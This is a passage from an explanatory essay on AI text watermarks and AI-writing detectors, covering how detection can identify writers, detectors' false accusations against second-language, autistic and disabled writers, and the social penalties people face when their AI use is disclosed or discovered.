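The provider's records are a separate danger. A chatbot company may hold a user's email address, payment details, network addresses and the conversation itself. In many countries, courts and police can order the company to hand over these records, whether or not the content is watermarked. An investigator who already suspects someone can ask for her chats directly. Her employer may not need an order if she used a work account whose records it controls.

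The watermark matters more when an investigator has a memo but no suspect, and wants a provider to search its stored conversations for the memo's words. The investigator could in theory ask every large provider, but where the law requires grounds for such a request, a guess about which one generated the memo may not be enough.

A positive test could supply those grounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 12% chance that a particular company's model helped to write the memo. If its detector catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others, a positive result raises that chance to

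(0.12 × 0.80) / (0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

A negative result lowers it to about 3%. The investigator still doesn't know who wrote the memo, but he now has a strong case for asking one particular company to search its records. The search may fail if the company has deleted the conversation or if the writer has since changed the text so much that it no longer resembles the stored version.

How useful the mark is depends on who is looking for it. It gives police who can obtain chat records a reason to approach one company. Employers outside the preview gain little for now, though a public detector or a signpost would change that. A foreign government with no legal power over the provider can't get the chats, so the watermark might be its only technical clue, but it would need to find an eligible organisation willing to run the test.

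In the example of the 400-person office, a saved conversation can reveal much more than a watermark. Identifying one author among 400 employees takes log₂(400), or about 8.6 bits of information. The watermark supplied 3.7 bits if the company knew everyone who used the chatbot, and about 0.7 if staff also had private accounts. A stored chat that contains the memo and belongs to a named account could supply all 8.6.

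## Detectors that wrongly accuse human writers

AI companies can limit who tests for a text watermark, but any teacher or editor can run a text through a style-based detector. The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI output on the kinds of writing researchers have tested. Many free ones still do so often, and almost nobody has measured how often detectors misjudge disabled writers.

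### Why predictable wording raises suspicion

The simplest style-based detectors measure how easily a language model could have predicted a text. Suppose a student writes "I strongly agree". After "I strongly", a model might give "agree" a probability of 0.5 and a rarer word, "demur", a probability of 0.001. The detector takes −ln p for each word, which is 0.7 for "agree" and 6.9 for "demur". It averages these values over all N words, and the exponential of that average is the text's perplexity:

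perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 12 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely words.

AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, meaning its words are predictable, because models mostly generate words to which they assign high probability. People who know fewer English words, or who rely on phrases they learned for an exam, also write predictable text. A detector that uses only perplexity can't distinguish their writing from AI-written text.

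The type of text matters as much as the writer. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured Czech texts with one language model. Their figures correspond to a perplexity of about 27 for human writing, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and 8.5 for AI-written imitations of it. Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT came to about 10. By this measure, human-written abstracts are much closer to AI output than to journalism, so a threshold that suits newspapers would wrongly flag many students.

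Newer detectors use more than raw predictability. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes tools that compare probabilities in more elaborate ways, for instance across different language models. It also describes classifiers, which learn from large collections of texts labelled as human or AI. Pangram is a classifier. Classifiers do best on texts like the ones they learned from. Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, reports accuracy close to 100% for detectors that her team built to find ChatGPT essays in one exam, the GRE.

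Classifiers can also learn cues that have nothing to do with authorship. Al Ali and colleagues trained one that recognised 72% of a set of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human. They then noticed that the essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the share fell to 42%.

### The 2023 study of TOEFL essays

Much of the concern about second-language writers goes back to one small study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They also tested 88 essays by American eighth-graders for comparison. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL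 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To see whether plain vocabulary was to blame, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average rate of flags fell from 61% to about 12%. Actual AI assistance had made the essays look more human, an irony that Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*

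The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the rate of flags rose from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay and a flag was no longer clearly wrong. The experiment with richer vocabulary doesn't have this problem, because the rate should have gone up if the detectors had been responding to AI involvement.

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and warned that the sample was small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model. All the second-language essays were written for one exam and came from one website. The two groups of writers also differed in age, and probably in topic and preparation, so language background may not explain the whole gap. The 61% figure comes from early detectors tested on exam essays and is a poor guide to how current detectors perform.

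### Second-language writers in newer tests

Al Ali and colleagues ran a more recent commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. Plagramme was a large improvement, but it still wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%), compared with none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relation to perplexity, so something other than predictable wording must have caused these errors.

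In Czech, the gap nearly disappeared. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 sampled essays by non-native speakers and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren, and the researchers' own detectors showed no consistent bias either. The learners' Czech was less predictable than the native speakers', probably because Czech has complicated word endings and language models assign low probability to misspelt or wrongly inflected words. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity while mistakes raise it, and the balance depends on the language. Perplexity also fell as the learners became more advanced. If a detector does rely on perplexity, learners who correct all their errors may be more likely to be falsely flagged than those who leave them in.

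*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, by Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison of writer groups. They tested 16 detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero, on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of which 10,664 were by English learners. Most of the detectors rated the learners' essays as more machine-like, and learner status substantially influenced the errors of four of them.

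Those four were mostly bad detectors. On a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, they scored 0.26, 0.48, 0.67 and 0.81. The most accurate of the 16, a free detector called Desklib, scored 0.99, and its average scores for learners and other pupils differed by only 0.001. In this study, choosing a good detector would have removed most of the disadvantage. Pindrop, the company where the researchers work, describes the effect on learners as usually small. But averages can hide worse treatment of some learners, and Stowe and colleagues found that the detectors flagged essays by non-White learners disproportionately often compared with essays by White learners.

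For researchers who publish in a second language, the risk of a false accusation also depends on which detector is used. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from Wordvice, an English editing company where one of them works, and ran 13 free detectors on them. For the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on raw predictability flagged practically every manuscript, while Binoculars, which compares probabilities from different models, flagged almost none. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so these rates aren't evidence of bias against second-language writers. A tool that flags everything would presumably flag native speakers too. Still, an editor who picks a free detector at random could wrongly accuse many writers.

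Wordvice's records also contain each manuscript after a native speaker edited it, so the two versions have the same author and content. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of the detector MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%. So researchers can't count on professional editing to protect them from being wrongly flagged, even though Wordvice forbids its editors to let AI rewrite anything.

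*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that part of a group's higher error rate may come from the conditions under which its members usually write rather than from their language background. For example, a detector might flag someone's TOEFL practice essay, which follows a template, but not the same person's letter to a friend.

### What current commercial detectors get wrong

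Pangram and GPTZero have done much better in recent tests than the tools of 2023. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, or 0.02%, and the true rate is probably no higher than 0.11%. This matters to scientists because the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among its screening tools and the AI conference NeurIPS used it on some submissions in 2026. The tradeoff was that Pangram labelled between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field.

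*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger set of web pages. Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of them, or about 8%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 1.5%.

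Unlike those three results, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) separates second-language writers from the rest. It uses applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants in the 2020 to 2022 cycles wrote their essays before they could realistically have used ChatGPT, so almost any flag on those essays is a mistake. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of them as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for people who had taken TOEFL or IELTS, another English test.

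This is the best available evidence that leading detectors have largely lost the bias they had in 2023. But applicants to a competitive programme write better English than most learners, and Isley and colleagues give no separate rate for each group. With so few false flags, a modest gap between groups would also be hard to see.

| Texts | Detector | Second-language writers flagged | Comparison group flagged |
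|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays and US eighth-grade essays | Average of seven in 2023 | 61% of 91 | 5% of 88 |
| The same essays, tested again | Plagramme | 23% of 91 | 0% of 88 |
| Essays in Czech | Plagramme | 2% of 100 | 1% of 100 |
| Academic manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 free detectors | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector | No comparison group |
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero and Pangram | No separate rate, but no gap found | 0.0% to 0.3% of all essays |

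The low rates for admissions essays hold only if "AI" is the only label that counts against an applicant. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", or partly human and partly AI. If an admissions office treated that label as proof of AI use, Pangram's false-positive rate on the old essays would rise to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so between 6% and 12% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. File preparation also affected the results. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting, 865 essays across all six years changed from AI to non-AI.

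Light editing by a chatbot makes it harder to say whether a detector's flag is a mistake. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after light AI edits to published abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. AI had edited these texts, so the flags are not plainly false, but a person had done nearly all the writing. A second-language researcher who uses a chatbot to tidy her English may be accused because of a detector that would not have flagged her original draft.

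### Autistic, dyslexic and other disabled writers

No sound estimate exists of how often current detectors misjudge autistic writers, dyslexic writers or disabled writers as a whole. The closest attempt for autism is *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), which used about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. That is four extra false flags per thousand posts, assuming people wrote them all. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, so that length couldn't explain the difference, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

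The gap is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of how detectors treat autistic students today, because OpenAI built this one to recognise GPT-2 and the texts were casual posts rather than essays. The researchers also couldn't check who was autistic. Many people posting in the general forums may be, and some in the autism forums are not, which could have made the measured gap smaller than the real one. Some recent posts may have been AI-written, which could have distorted the gap in either direction. Predictable wording doesn't seem to explain the gap, since average perplexity was about the same in both groups.

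*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four free detectors on essays by pupils with and without a recorded disability, with several thousand texts in each group. A single yes-or-no label covers every kind of disability, so the data can't show anything about dyslexia in particular. The paper is also unclear about whether its main measure refers to recognising human text or AI text, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate. Results for pupils with a disability were lower than for other pupils with the Desklib detector (0.81 against 0.84) but higher with ZipPy (0.26 against 0.15).

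Dyslexia could make a detector either more or less likely to flag a writer's text. Spelling mistakes make a text less predictable, as they did in the Czech essays, so a perplexity-based tool should be less likely to flag it. A spelling checker removes those mistakes and may leave short, plain sentences, which the tool could be more likely to flag. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Individual accounts are easier to find than error rates. Chambers and Kelley describe a university professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason. An autistic student whose professor had falsely accused her attributed the accusation to her "formulaic" style. Two academics ran their own writing through several detectors and got far more false flags than the makers advertised. They suspected that their neurodivergence played a part, and other neurodivergent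 writers then contacted them with similar stories. These accounts show that false accusations happen and hurt people, but not whether autistic people receive more of them than others do, because people whose writing is classified correctly have no reason to write in.

In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These figures can't be used to calculate a detector's error rate for any group, because some teachers may have acted on a hunch without using any software, and some teenagers may have denied AI use that really took place.

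### How many flags are wrong

The likelihood that a flagged student cheated depends partly on how many students used AI, so a teacher can't work it out from the detector's false-positive rate alone, even if that rate is accurate.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector flags 90 of those 100. If the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so one in eleven of its 99 flags is wrong. If the rate is 10%, it flags 90 human essays, and half of its 180 flags are wrong, even though it classifies 90% of both the AI and the human essays correctly.

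The result is worse in an honest class, because there are fewer real cases to find.

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays | Wrong flags if AI wrote 10 of 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 180 | 99 of 108 |
| 1% | 9 of 99 | About 10 of 19 |
| 0.02% | Fewer than 1 of about 90 | Fewer than 1 of about 9 |

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram's account of its own detector, gives a competitor's false-positive rate as 9.24% and argues that most of the texts such a tool flags will be human-written, since people write most documents. Pangram had an obvious interest in that comparison, but the reasoning is right wherever AI text is rare.

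Unequal error rates concentrate false accusations on particular groups of writers. Suppose second-language students wrote 200 of the 900 human essays, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. It would falsely accuse 20 second-language students and 7 others, so a group that wrote 22% of the human essays would receive 74% of the false accusations. The university would not notice this disparity from the overall false-positive rate, which looks low at 3%.

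### From a score to an accusation

A detector's output often looks more certain than it is. Schnell describes an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The number could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-like. An instructor who takes it to mean a 98% chance of cheating may be badly wrong. In the example with 180 flags, a flagged essay has a 50% chance of being AI-written.

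An accused writer also has little evidence to rebut, because a style-based detector has no source passage to show. A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student supposedly copied, and the student can reply that it is a common phrase or a properly marked quotation. The writers Johnston describes were in the first position, left guessing why editors' software had flagged them. Some writers fear losing a job or their reputation before they can prove a false flag wrong.

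Asking a person to confirm the result may not help much. Stowe and colleagues had expert annotators judge student essays, and their accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about the same as chance, though their errors showed no significant bias against any of the groups. Other people are excellent at the task, but a student can't know which kind of reader will judge her. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment in which five people who use language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles.

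Admissions officers fell somewhere in between. Isley and colleagues showed five of them 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. The published figures imply that the officers suspected about one in three human essays. At that rate, they would suspect about 300 honest students among the 1,000 essays above, while a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9. Banning detectors would therefore not end false accusations, and might increase them if teachers kept looking for AI by eye.

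One accusation can also affect many people at once. In 2023, a professor in Texas accused his class of using ChatGPT and put the students' diplomas at risk, according to a Washington Post report that Chambers and Kelley cite.

### Why writing style matters less to a watermark test

A watermark detector checks words against a secret key, so in human writing a common word like "agree" is as likely to get a high score as a rarer one like "demur". *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of detection methods, concludes that watermark detection therefore avoids the bias against non-native writers.

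In principle, then, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate gives a Chinese student, an autistic professor and a native-speaking novelist the same 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. In the university example, 9 of the 99 flags would still be wrong, but they should not be concentrated in one group.

Repetition is one of two practical problems that could make false positives partly depend on writing style again. If a 400-word text consisted entirely of runs that appear twice, and a detector counted both copies instead of ignoring the duplicate, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 5%. Most of the added false positives would affect people who repeat set phrases, whether from habit or because they know few alternatives.

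The other problem is that a provider uses the same key for a long time. The scores of unmarked words are random across all possible keys, but under any one key a stock phrase scores the same in every essay. Suppose learners on the same course all memorise phrases that make up 40 words of a 400-word essay. Under Aaronson's scoring method, a moderately unlucky key would raise their false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.7%, and an equally lucky one would lower it to about 0.3%. These differences are tiny compared with those in the 2023 study, but they would affect the same people every time until the provider changed the key.

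Neither effect is hard to check, but outsiders need access to a detector. An independent test could take human essays written before watermarking began, with records of the writers' language backgrounds and disabilities, and compare false-positive rates by group. Stowe and colleagues' collection is large enough for the language comparison, with 10,664 essays by learners and 31,079 by other pupils. If the false-positive rate is near 1%, the collection would probably reveal a gap of 0.3 percentage points. The provider could run the essays through its detector and publish the counts without giving anyone the key. Somebody would first have to collect essays by autistic and dyslexic writers to compare those groups.

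## When a correct finding of AI use leads to unfair treatment

Even if a detector never made a mistake, people could wrongly conclude from a positive result that the writer is lazy or can't do the work.

Suppose two biologists make equally good discoveries. One grew up in Leeds and writes her paper in English without AI. The other writes hers in Portuguese and has Claude translate it. The second biologist probably worked longer, but only her paper has a watermark, which is strong because Claude chose nearly every English word. A journal editor who tests both papers can learn something about how they were worded, but not who had the ideas or whether the experiments were sound. He would be penalising the second biologist for her first language if he trusted her paper less because of the result.

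### How people judge someone who used AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona provide the broadest evidence, from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less for using AI in grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

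Some of this distrust is reasonable, since a student may want the professor's own judgement of an essay. A biologist's readers, however, mainly want her results and have little reason to care who chose the English words. The proofreading result suggests that many people don't distinguish between the two cases.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a personnel manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who objected called the practice unusual or insincere, or said she was "taking the easy route". These objections make sense for a manager who hands over a decision about people's careers, but they fit the biologist badly because she wrote a whole paper before the AI did anything.

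In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) of Duke University report four preregistered experiments on judgements of competence, with 4,439 participants. People who use AI at work expected others to think less of them, and others did. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, adds that observers judged AI users more harshly than people who got help from a colleague. So readers would probably have thought better of the biologist if she had asked a bilingual colleague to translate her paper, even though she would have had just as much help.

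The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. People may come to see translation as such a task, at least for technical writing.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what happens when a reader finds a watermark after reading. In the study, 261 people in Japan read short texts, such as a news report or an apology, and rated the author. The researchers then told each reader that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written all the texts, so the stated share was unrelated to their quality. The higher the stated share, the more the author's ratings for trust, competence and likability fell. A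 text translated by AI would presumably count as 100%, even if every idea in it was the author's.

The label also changed how people read the same words. Of the 929 comments readers wrote to explain their new ratings, 132 mentioned a mechanical or unnatural style. One reader who was told that a report contained no AI text praised its author as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", although the report had no human author. The most common theme, however, was that the author had used AI appropriately as an aid. It appeared in 183 comments, about two-thirds of which concerned texts labelled as less than 50% AI-generated.

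Writers of personal messages lost the most likability, about half a point more on a seven-point scale than writers of descriptive texts such as news reports. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* similarly reports that people object more to AI in social tasks than in technical ones, because using it suggests that the user cares less. A refugee who has a chatbot translate a thank-you letter to her neighbours may care a great deal, but she would face this suspicion too.

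### How large the penalty is

In some experiments, the penalty for disclosing AI use was small. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article, with or without a note that AI tools had assisted. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

Software engineers provide a clearer test because reviewers can judge identical code. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) gives the sample as 1,026 people. The penalty averaged 0.31 standard deviations and came almost entirely from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves, who marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among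 those who did.

These breakdowns come from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar experiment at Microsoft. In it, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and AI use. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, while a junior job title lowered both. Almost all the engineers (98%) used AI to write code, so the result fits the earlier finding that AI users don't penalise one another. However, some may have missed the label, which appeared in an ordinary message beside the code.

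| What people judged | Participants | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Professors, firms and designers, among others | More than 5,000 in 13 experiments | Trust 16% to 20% lower in the published examples |
| One news article | 1,970 | Ratings less than 0.15 points lower out of 7 |
| Code, with 41% of reviewers using AI | 1,026 | Competence 9% lower |
| Code at Microsoft, with 98% using AI | 447 | None detected |

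Even a modest penalty can decide the outcome when many people compete for few places. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gives the acceptance rate at ICLR, a leading AI conference, as about 27%. Suppose a conference with that rate ranks papers by scores that follow a bell curve. A penalty of 0.31 standard deviations would cut a paper's chance of acceptance from 27% to 18%. The chance would be 14% with reviewers who don't use AI and 26% with reviewers who do. Papers differ more in quality than copies of the same code, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

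AI systems now do some of this judging. In Cheong and colleagues' study, two older models rated the article about 0.1 points lower when it carried the AI note. The AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* did not rate papers significantly lower when their authors disclosed AI help with writing, but all of them gave lower ratings to papers by an AI author. An author's statement can explain whether AI helped with the writing or was the author, which a watermark can't show. A journal that gave an AI reviewer only the watermark test result would therefore remove the information that protected the author.

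### Why discovery costs more than disclosure

In most of these experiments, people learned about the AI use through disclosure. A watermark lets someone else discover it. Schilke told Ober that being exposed by a detector or another person lowers trust even more than admitting AI use, and called such exposure "the worst possible outcome".

*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, similarly found that revealing concealed AI use later reduced an article's credibility, while a byline that mentioned AI from the start did not significantly reduce it. These results are preliminary and conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that open disclosure also reduces trust, but in both studies late discovery was worse than open disclosure.

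The risk of exposure puts pressure on writers to disclose. If an open statement lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30% (the second figure is invented), silence is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below 60%. A watermark raises that chance, most of all for translations. The biologist therefore has a stronger reason to announce her use of AI than a native speaker who had a chatbot tidy a few sentences, and she more often loses trust by announcing it.

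Many people in her position won't think they're hiding anything. Someone who has used translation software for years may never have mentioned it, just as other writers don't mention using a spell checker. When a test finds the watermark, others may think she deliberately hid her use of the software.

### Whether some authors pay more

The evidence on race and gender is mixed. Cheong and colleagues varied the author's photograph, name, pronouns and biography to suggest different races and genders, and human readers penalised AI use about equally for all of them. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that, among 1,030 people who assessed advertisements for fictitious doctors, the penalty for using AI also depended little on the doctor's demographics. Acar and colleagues, however, found a larger penalty for women and older engineers.

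A British survey also suggests that women are judged more harshly than men for using AI. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) describes the survey, by the think-tank founder Zehra Chatoo. She showed two groups the same CV, under the name Emily Clarke for one and James Clarke for the other, and told both that AI had helped to write it. Readers were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence as James's. "She can't even write a CV herself," one wrote, while another said James "just needed a bit of help". But neither group saw the CV without the AI label, so the survey can't show how much of the gap came from AI use and how much from ordinary prejudice against women.

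None of these experiments varied the author's first language. Even if readers penalised every marked text equally, second-language writers could be penalised more often than others because more of their texts carry marks. Suppose 60% of papers by second-language authors have a watermark, compared with 10% of other papers, and that marked papers have an 18% chance of acceptance and unmarked papers a 27% chance, whoever wrote them. The conference would accept about 22% of papers by second-language authors and 26% of the rest.

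### Help with English as a sign of origin

Researchers who write in a second language are at a disadvantage even without AI. Taubenheim (2025), in *From Language Barrier to AI Bias*, recalls reviewers demanding that a native speaker edit a paper, and says journals have rejected papers with robust data because of the English. Taubenheim, a German microbiologist who advises journals on research integrity, also cites a study in which the same abstracts got higher ratings for scientific quality when written in more native-like English. Professional editing is too expensive for many researchers, so a chatbot is often the only affordable help.

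Most publishers allow authors to use AI for grammar, conciseness and clarity if they disclose it. Reviewers may penalize an author for her English if she doesn't use AI, or for the disclosure if she does.

Signs of AI help can suggest a writer's background, much as an accent does. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. Reviewers at ICLR don't see authors' names, but their comments on writing were biased against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. The bias changed little after ChatGPT appeared. In interviews with 14 participants, reviewers said they now took a ChatGPT-like style as a clue to an author's background, and authors described removing features that might give them away.

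Reviewers who write in a second language can have the same reflex. In *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025), a researcher called Alex uses ChatGPT mainly to remove grammatical errors and what he calls a "Chinglish feeling" from his English. When the language of an anonymous paper he is reviewing suggests a Chinese author, he looks harder for mistakes.

A watermark would give reviewers a more reliable clue to an author's first language than style does. At the conference above, 60% of papers by second-language authors and 10% of others carry a mark. If second-language authors write 40% of the submissions, a marked paper has an 80% chance of coming from one of them. If the organisers passed test results to reviewers, they would partly undo the anonymity that is supposed to keep an author's origin out of the decision.

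OpenAI foresaw the problem in 2024, when it was still deciding whether to release its first text watermark. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company's warning that the mark could "stigmatize" AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because customers might prefer a chatbot that doesn't mark their text. But the later experiments support its concern, and the design of its new watermark for EU users would not prevent the stigma.

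### How writers reacted to Claude's watermark

Many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, according to Monash Lens. One complained on Reddit that they had supplied the instructions, decisions and "countless refinements" and that Claude was only the tool. *The Stamp of Shame* (2026), by the academic editing firm Lex Academic, warned researchers about the mark. The firm might gain if researchers stopped using chatbots.

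*RIP Claude* (2026) is a post by a "furious" blogger, Rands in Repose, who wrote the management book *Managing Humans*. The blogger says they write their books entirely themselves but have used chatbots for editing and research for years. They list proofreading, translation and critique among the uses that lead to a text being marked, and complain that nobody can opt out. They planned to keep all Claude text out of future writing projects and look for another tool. They viewed code differently because they didn't claim to have written it.

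The worry about proofreading was mostly exaggerated for a blog post but more reasonable for a book-length text. The blogger could also go back to a human editor, as one commenter suggested, but someone who needs a 40-page asylum statement in English within days may not have that option.

The comments show why writers worry. One reader compared a book with any AI text in it to watered-down beer, and said the amount of water made no difference. Another was very frustrated to learn that AI had "barely grazed" something. These readers are unlikely to change their minds if a detector reports a weak mark, or if the author explains that the AI only corrected the commas.

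A third commenter admitted that all of their long-form writing was "AI touched". If enough writers did the same, readers would learn little about any one of them from a mark. The Microsoft experiment suggests that this can happen in a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI, but a novelist's readers may take much longer to accept AI use, if they ever do.

### Disabled writers and forced disclosure

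*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of language models. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises surveys of how disabled students use them. Students with conditions such as ADHD, dyslexia and autism commonly used ChatGPT when they had trouble concentrating or organising their thoughts. Students with visual or hearing impairments used it to summarise texts, structure assignments and deal with language difficulties.

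How strong a mark they leave depends on what the AI replaces.

| What the AI does | Likely mark |
|---|---|
| Corrects a dyslexic writer's spelling | Usually too weak to detect in a short text |
| Puts a writer's own sentences in order | Weak, if it keeps her wording |
| Expands brief notes for someone who finds typing painful | Strong |
| Types out dictated speech word for word | Little or none in the text |
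| Speaks typed words aloud for someone who can't talk | A watermark in the audio, if the provider adds one |

Someone who can type only a few words at a time has to use an AI model to write most of the sentence, even if she knows exactly what she wants to say.

A watermark can lead someone to disclose a disability if another person demands to know why they used AI. Suppose a manager finds that an employee's reports all test positive for a watermark and asks why she doesn't write them herself. She has ADHD and uses a chatbot to turn her scattered notes into paragraphs. She can tell him about a condition that she may have kept private for years, or say nothing and risk him deciding that she is lazy.

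Having to explain why a text is marked as AI-generated can defeat the purpose of using AI. According to research cited in *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), neurodivergent people use AI to start tasks and cope with fatigue, and one of their main uses is to mask neurodivergent traits and communicate in the way others expect. If an autistic employee has a chatbot soften her emails so that colleagues won't notice her autism, she would have to tell them she is autistic to explain the mark.

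She may then face a second penalty, for the disability. Automated judges can penalize disability too. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study in which GPT-based screening marked down CVs that listed disability-related credentials.

Many countries require employers and schools to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes that let a disabled person work or study and don't place an excessive burden on the organisation. The Americans with Disabilities Act and an EU directive on equal treatment in employment include this duty, as does Britain's Equality Act, which calls the changes reasonable adjustments. These laws are older than chatbots and don't mention AI writing aids. In principle, permission to use an AI writing aid could be an accommodation, just like permission to dictate. An employer could also agree not to count a positive watermark test against the employee.

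But the duty protects people mainly after they disclose. The American law, for example, covers limitations that the employer knows about, and the employer can ask for medical evidence if the need isn't obvious. The employer must keep that evidence confidential, but this doesn't help an employee who has to explain herself on the spot to a client or colleague. Freelance writers are worse off, because the American employment rules generally don't cover independent contractors.

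A narrow exemption can reveal who has a disability. Suppose a school bans AI writing aids but exempts two disabled pupils in a class of 30. If classmates hear that an essay tested positive for AI use and that its author wasn't punished, they can guess that she is one of the two. If the school let everyone use AI for spelling and phrasing, they couldn't infer anything about her health from the same result.

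### Whether readers are entitled to know

A writer can object to watermarks without wanting to deceive anyone. The autistic employee wants to protect private medical information and may be entirely honest about her work. Her case is a counterexample to the claim, in a comment quoted by Monash Lens, that "the only reason you wouldn't want [watermarks] is to lie to people." Still, readers often have a legitimate interest in knowing how a text was produced.

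In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), people who judged imagined cases as readers were more likely to consider disclosure necessary than people who judged them as writers. Support for disclosure grew when the AI's contribution was hard to replace or the writer adopted it directly. A translation for someone who can't write English meets both conditions, so many readers would probably expect the biologist to disclose hers.

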